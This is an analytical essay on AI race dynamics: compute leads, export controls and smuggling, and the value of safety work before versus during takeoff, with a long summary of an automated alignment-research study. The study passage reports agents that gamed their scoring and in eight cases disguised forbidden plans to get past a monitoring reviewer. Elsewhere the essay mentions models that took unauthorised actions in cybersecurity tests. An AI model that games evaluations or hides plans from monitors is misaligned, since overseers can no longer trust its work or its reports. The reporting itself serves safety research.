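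So far the United States has used its lead mainly to move faster. China's share of compute ownership has fallen over time, but American companies have kept increasing their training compute, and the president has rejected a slowdown. However, the heads of several American AI companies endorsed pacing in September 2026, while the lead was large. They might have been less willing if China had been level with the United States.

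### Faster growth everywhere or on one side

A lead in compute can be measured as a ratio or in time, and faster growth affects the two differently. Suppose the United States has 7.2 times as much compute as China, and both countries' compute grows 2.5× a year. China's industry ministry reports about that much growth, according to Freedom Bunker (2026). The table shows the lead after one year under various growth rates. The last column shows how long China would then need to reach the current American total at its own growth rate.

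| American growth | Chinese growth | Ratio after a year | China's lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | 2.5× | 7.2 | 26 months |
| 3.5× | 3.5× | 7.2 | 19 months |
| 1.5× | 1.5× | 7.2 | 58 months |
| 3.5× | 2.5× | 10.1 | 30 months |
| 1.5× | 2.5× | 4.3 | 19 months |

If compute grows faster everywhere, the ratio stays the same but the lag shrinks by seven months, as much as it would if American growth alone fell to 1.5×. A leader that wants time for safety work should therefore not welcome better or cheaper chips for everyone. If growth slows on both sides, the leader has more than twice as much time.

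Faster American compute growth adds only four months to the country's lead, and those months help only if the country uses them to be more cautious. An advocate who relies on the lead would do better to support export controls and action against smuggling, which preserve it without speeding up American AI.

### Whether an American slowdown moves building abroad

An opinion piece on Freedom Bunker calls a national moratorium on data centres a gift to Beijing. It argues that how fast a country adds compute matters more than how much it has. In its account, China lacks advanced chips and the United States lacks power and political support, so a moratorium would add a second American bottleneck while Huawei caught up. The piece is right that a pause could shrink the American lead, which would fall from 7.2-fold to 2.9-fold if the United States added nothing for a year while China's compute grew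 2.5×.

But by the same account, China is short of chips, not buildings. If Ohio blocks a data centre, the chips meant for it help China only if they get past the export controls. Since chips are scarce, another buyer will probably take them, and the nearest one with enough electricity may be in another American state. Some will go abroad. According to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, developers and governments have announced large data centres totalling almost 24 gigawatts in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil, though the largest may be riskier to carry out than projects in the US or Europe. Those countries have their own reasons to want data centres, so the announcements do not show that American restrictions are pushing projects abroad.

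The American lead over China depends more on where chips go than on how many leave the United States. If American growth falls to 1.5× for a year, the country goes without chips equal to its entire current stock. If nobody installs those chips, the lead is 4.3-fold. If American companies install half of them in friendly countries, the lead by ownership is about 5.8-fold, and the companies and their government keep some control over the chips. If a tenth of the forgone chips reach China instead, the lead is 3.4-fold.

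Leaks on that scale are plausible. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers this mismatch consistent with smuggling. Chinese companies can also rent computing power abroad without importing anything. A slowdown in American construction would therefore be safer with tighter controls on foreign sites. The export ban in the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill would prevent much of the relocation, but it would also cut off allies that have no comparable laws.

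### Observations that would show the direction

Researchers could use the memory shortage to test the two claims about companies by comparing those that receive their chips late with those that receive them on time, and seeing what the delayed ones cut. If the delayed companies postpone training and keep their safety teams supplied, MacCarthy and Klaus are right about the incentive. If they shorten testing or take compute away from safety research, scarcity is making the race more dangerous. Whichever effect appears should reverse when new memory factories open in 2028. Researchers could also count the developers training near the frontier before and after the factories open to see whether cheaper compute brings in rivals.

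For states, the best evidence would come from sudden changes in the lead. If the United States allowed large chip exports to China, we could see whether American officials and companies became less willing to accept delays as China caught up. It would be just as informative if the United States tightened export controls and its lead grew, but nobody slowed down.

Relocation should be the easiest of these to observe. When a state blocks a project, the company's later filings and orders show whether it cancelled the chips, moved them to another state or sent them abroad. Epoch AI has also begun publishing estimates of AI chip imports by country, which should reveal a large shift within months.

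## Is a year worth more before takeoff or during it?

A lead in compute or a slower takeoff makes AI safer only if somebody uses the extra time. People who want developers to spend early would give up some time before takeoff to get more time during it. Hadshar and Lintz think researchers and regulators can do more with time during takeoff. If they are wrong, early spending raises the risk even when it slows takeoff as intended.

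### The terms of the trade

Suppose a push removes b years before takeoff and adds d years during it. Let B be the amount by which a year before takeoff reduces the risk of catastrophe, and D the amount for a year of takeoff. The push lowers the risk only if

d × D > b × B

In the earlier worked example, faster spending made takeoff start 0.56 years sooner and didn't change when it ended, so b and d are both 0.56. Faster spending therefore helps if D is larger than B. Faster chip improvement shortened the time before takeoff by 0.25 years and takeoff itself by 1.40 years. That makes d negative, so faster chip improvement does harm for any positive values of B and D, and does more harm the more a year of takeoff is worth.

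The last column of the table assumes, for illustration, that a year before takeoff lowers the risk by 1 percentage point and a year during takeoff lowers it by 2.

| Push | b (years) | d (years) | D must be more than | Effect on risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster spending, same limit | 0.56 | 0.56 | B | Falls 0.56 points |
| Faster spending that also doubles the limit | 0.56 | 0.07 | 8 × B | Rises 0.43 points |
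| Chips improve 2× a year instead of 1.35× | 0.25 | −1.40 | No value is enough | Rises 3.05 points |

Even the first row is probably too generous. All the extra time comes early in takeoff, so the push trades months just before takeoff for months just after it starts. These two periods are probably worth about the same, however valuable the final year may be.

A researcher replying to Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* applied similar reasoning to AI progress in general. They guessed that making AI look a year more advanced now would bring dangerous AI forward by only half a year, because raising money, improving chips and training staff all take time. The world would lose a year now but gain half a year later, and would break even if the later time were worth twice as much. The researcher thought most safety work was at most a tenth as valuable as work done closer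 to a catastrophe, though the average gap was smaller, and still concluded that faster progress had probably been harmful since about GPT-3. Another commenter agreed that faster progress now probably means slower progress later, but urged caution because preliminary, unpublished data on AI and other technologies showed no such slowing after large advances.

### Studying the systems themselves

The main reason to value a year during takeoff more is that researchers will have the dangerous systems, or close relatives of them, to study. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls this a "safety windfall". Before AGI exists, researchers can only study weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Afterwards they can study AGI itself under controlled conditions and use it to help with safety research. Bostrom expects safety progress to be very rapid for a few weeks or months,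 fast for about another year, back to roughly its pre-AGI rate for several years, and then very slow.

These rates are unmeasured assumptions. If they are right, the most valuable time comes just after AGI arrives, and early spending does not extend that time in the worked example.

Anthropic's experience in 2026 shows both the benefit and the limits of studying real systems. Anthropic reviewed the unauthorised actions its models had taken in cybersecurity tests and acknowledged that its audits before release had given no warning of such serious misalignment. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution. Researchers might not have thought of that test without the incidents. But they already had the models before the incidents and still missed the problem, and with a more capable system they might not have time to learn from such a mistake.

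Governments also pay more attention once AI is visibly dangerous. The bill to ban superintelligence, the White House Accord and Amodei's first call for pacing all came within about two months of the July attack on Hugging Face. Bostrom adds that pausing too early may look pointless and make people less willing to pause again. Conjecture is less optimistic about the effects of attention, because some people who became alarmed about AI responded by building it faster.

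A year of takeoff also brings dangers. Bostrom mentions new bioweapons, swarms of autonomous drones and a higher risk of major war. D should therefore be the net effect on risk. If safety work in a year of takeoff lowers the risk by 3 points but these dangers raise it by 2, the year is worth only 1 point.

### AI systems as safety researchers

Time during takeoff would be worth much more if AI could do the safety research. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) is about whether models that help to build their successors can help alignment researchers as much. Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested this in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026) on ten problems that already have public benchmarks, including deception, flattering users and complying with disguised harmful requests.

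For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to improve a small open model. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results. A monitor checked the code for shortcuts, such as copying answers from a stronger model. The agent then trained the small model for about half an hour on one Nvidia H200, a separate program scored it, and the agents shared what they had learned. The score on each benchmark was

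share of gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

A model whose score rises from 0.4 to 0.7, where 1 is perfect, has closed half the gap to a perfect score. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each of three to five benchmarks. This mean is zero if the score on any one benchmark doesn't improve.

According to Anthropic's summary, the best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the problem. For all ten problems, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further tests still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

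Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human one on every problem. The comparison favored the agents, because the people could not test and revise their ideas and the agents' best method was chosen from about 150 attempts. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average and the human proposals closed 20%, but the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one.

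The improvements may have weakened instruction-following. Scores on a test of this skill fell for all ten winning methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The methods still passed the check on general ability, because it could detect only falls of more than about 11 to 13 points.

Chen and colleagues then tried something closer to what developers would need during takeoff. They had Claude Sonnet 5 align an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap in 60 hours, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. However, Sonnet 5 tuned its methods on the same type of automated audit that produced the score, and the early version had already received some alignment training. The two models are also only two points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the experiment provides little evidence about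 aligning a system far more capable than its supervisor.

A second monitor found that agents tried to cheat in 39 of 1,601 cases. In most of these, they retrained the same model in the hope of a lucky score, but in eight they disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of the attempts produced a winning method. The monitor could often read the agents' intentions in their written reasoning, which may not be possible with later models. Another Anthropic study, summarised on the company's Alignment Science Blog, found that teams of agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents. Laboratories would probably use such teams for safety research during takeoff.

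These results make later time look more valuable for problems with good benchmarks. They are weaker evidence about problems where people cannot easily recognise a correct answer, which is where untrustworthy help would do the most harm. They also raise the value of time now, because the kind of help they demonstrate is already available.

### Compute, people and ideas

More hardware could help safety research directly if a shortage of chips were holding it back. Chen and colleagues think researchers' time is the main shortage for the problems they studied, since people have to propose a method, run the experiment and check whether the fix works elsewhere. Training all 1,601 methods for half an hour each would take about 800 chip-hours, which a cluster of 100,000 H200s could supply in half a minute. Scoring the models and running the agents took more compute, but an agent still cost only about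 $4 an hour. Running five for 48 hours would cost $960, less than the $1,200 that Chen and colleagues would pay one researcher for eight hours.

The agents also didn't seem to lack ideas. Chen and colleagues gave 30 runs a human idea to start from and let 30 others choose their own direction, and the two groups did about equally well. But the agents relied heavily on ideas that people had already published. On flattery, 98% of their methods used a single known technique. In one test, removing the initial review of earlier research reduced the share of the gap they closed from 29.4% to 20.7%. That was a single run, but it suggests that research done before takeoff makes time during takeoff more productive. A push that removes early years could therefore also lower D.

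Compute could matter more for harder problems. Chen and colleagues note that some failures may appear only when an agent works for days, so observing them reliably could take many long runs. Suppose each trial took three days on 1,000 chips. A search of 150 trials would then need 10.8 million chip-hours, or four and a half days on the whole 100,000-chip cluster. Safety teams would have to compete with training and customers for those chips. Extra chips could not remove all the delay, because agents choose later trials partly based on the results of earlier ones.

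More hardware for everyone would also speed up capabilities work. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capabilities because feedback on capabilities is easier to get. If so, giving safety teams a larger share of existing chips would help more than making more chips for everyone.

A lab could measure some of this by giving several safety teams the same problem and varying which models they use, current ones or ones from a year earlier, and how many chips they get. If the teams with newer models made much faster progress, that would support the case that a year is worth more during takeoff. If extra chips made little difference, that would weaken the case for more hardware.

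### Work that takes calendar years

Some work is worth postponing because AI may be able to help with it later. One safety researcher resolved not to start a large engineering project without a clear reason to do it now, because AI was improving faster at writing code than at generating ideas. The researcher thought influencing policy and starting new research agendas should not wait, since ideas take time to spread.

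In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse examine which preparations can wait for aligned superintelligence. They think AI could bring a century of technological progress in under a decade, while people and institutions would speed up much less. To illustrate this, they imagine that the past century's technology had arrived on schedule but everyone had been awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. If events had instead happened ten times as fast, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours.

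Some problems will arrive before AI can help with them. For example, a small group might use fairly advanced AI to seize a country or a company, and later systems could not easily undo this because the group would control them. Some solutions also take years to prepare. Governments have to negotiate treaties, politicians and chief executives serve multi-year terms, and people need time to learn about the decisions they will face. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* gives the example of building a strong AI safety community in China, which would probably take a long time.

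Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of all of it. Once one country has superintelligence, it no longer has a reason to share.

How much a push harms this work depends on the deadline. If a treaty has to be in place before takeoff starts, negotiators lose about seven months under the faster spending in the worked example. If they need it only before takeoff ends, they lose no time, because takeoff ends on the same date. Faster chip improvement makes takeoff end 1.65 years sooner, so they lose time with either deadline.

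The same applies to the growth of the safety field. If the number of safety researchers grew 25% a year regardless of AI progress, faster spending would leave the field about 12% smaller when takeoff started but no smaller when it ended. Faster chip improvement would leave it about 31% smaller at the end. The field might instead grow faster as AI became more alarming, which would strengthen the case for early spending.

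MacAskill and Moorhouse do consider starting an intelligence explosion earlier so that it lasts longer and its fastest period is more manageable. But their example is faster progress in algorithms, which would leave less room for software to improve later. In the first section's example, human-level AI needs 1,000 times today's effective compute. If methods were 10 times as efficient as today's when it arrived, they could still improve another 1,000-fold. If they were 40 times as efficient, only a 250-fold improvement would remain. More hardware would have the opposite effect, because human-level AI would arrive with less efficient methods. The proposal therefore doesn't support a campaign for more chips, and starting earlier could still leave less time for treaties and the other preparations MacAskill and Moorhouse want finished early.

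### Hurrying for the sake of people now alive

Bostrom's 2026 paper contains the most developed argument for reaching AGI quickly and taking extra time afterwards. It considers only people who already exist. In its simplest model, they would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence, and about 1,400 years if superintelligence went well and kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Launching it immediately then increases their average remaining life as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97%, since 3% of 1,400 is roughly 40. A commenter in the online discussion of the paper warned against calling a 97% risk acceptable, because this model ignores how the benefits are shared and that people may value additional years less as their lives get longer.

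In the next model, waiting makes the launch safer, but people die in the meantime. Let p be the risk of catastrophe today, r the rate at which safety work reduces it, m the yearly death rate now and n the death rate after a successful launch. The delay that gives existing people the longest expected lives is

delay = ln[p × (m + r) ÷ (m − n)] ÷ r

If the answer is negative, they do best to launch at once. The table applies the formula to an initial risk of 20%, so a yearly fall of 10% lowers the risk to 18% in the first year.

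| Yearly fall in the risk | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 20% |
| 10% | 8 months | 19% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1% |

Waiting longest makes sense when safety work moves at a moderate pace. If the work is slow, waiting achieves too little to make up for the deaths that occur in the meantime, and if it is very fast, the launch is soon safe enough.

But the model exaggerates how many people would die during a short delay. To get an average of 40 more years of life, Bostrom assumes that 1 in 40 people, or 2.5%, die every year. The actual figure is about 0.75%, and it will rise only gradually as the people now alive get older. With a constant rate of 0.75%, the best delay in the second row would be 11 years instead of eight months. Eleven years is too long, because a constant rate ignores ageing, but it shows how much the case for hurrying depends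 on the assumed death rate. In Bostrom's fuller models, people should usually wait longer if they value distant years less, and wait less if life after superintelligence would be much better.

When Bostrom adds the safety windfall, existing people often do best if developers reach AGI sooner and then pause. In one of his cases, AGI is five years away by default, and the best choice is to launch after 1.3 years. Hurrying never makes the launch safer in this model, because safety work before AGI always reduces the risk somewhat and developers can pause afterwards however quickly they got there. It benefits existing people because fewer of them die while waiting and the survivors get a better life sooner. Someone who wanted only to minimise the risk from AI would take the full five years and then pause.

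This differs from the argument for a slow takeoff, which treats hurrying as a way to get more time later. In Bostrom's model, the later time comes from a deliberate pause, and competition limits its length. He thinks the most attractive pause would have the leading company use up its lead on extra precautions, but he estimates that current leads are a few months. A company with a three-month lead could use the first and most productive weeks of the windfall. It would have to persuade its rivals to pause too if it wanted most of the year of fast progress that follows.
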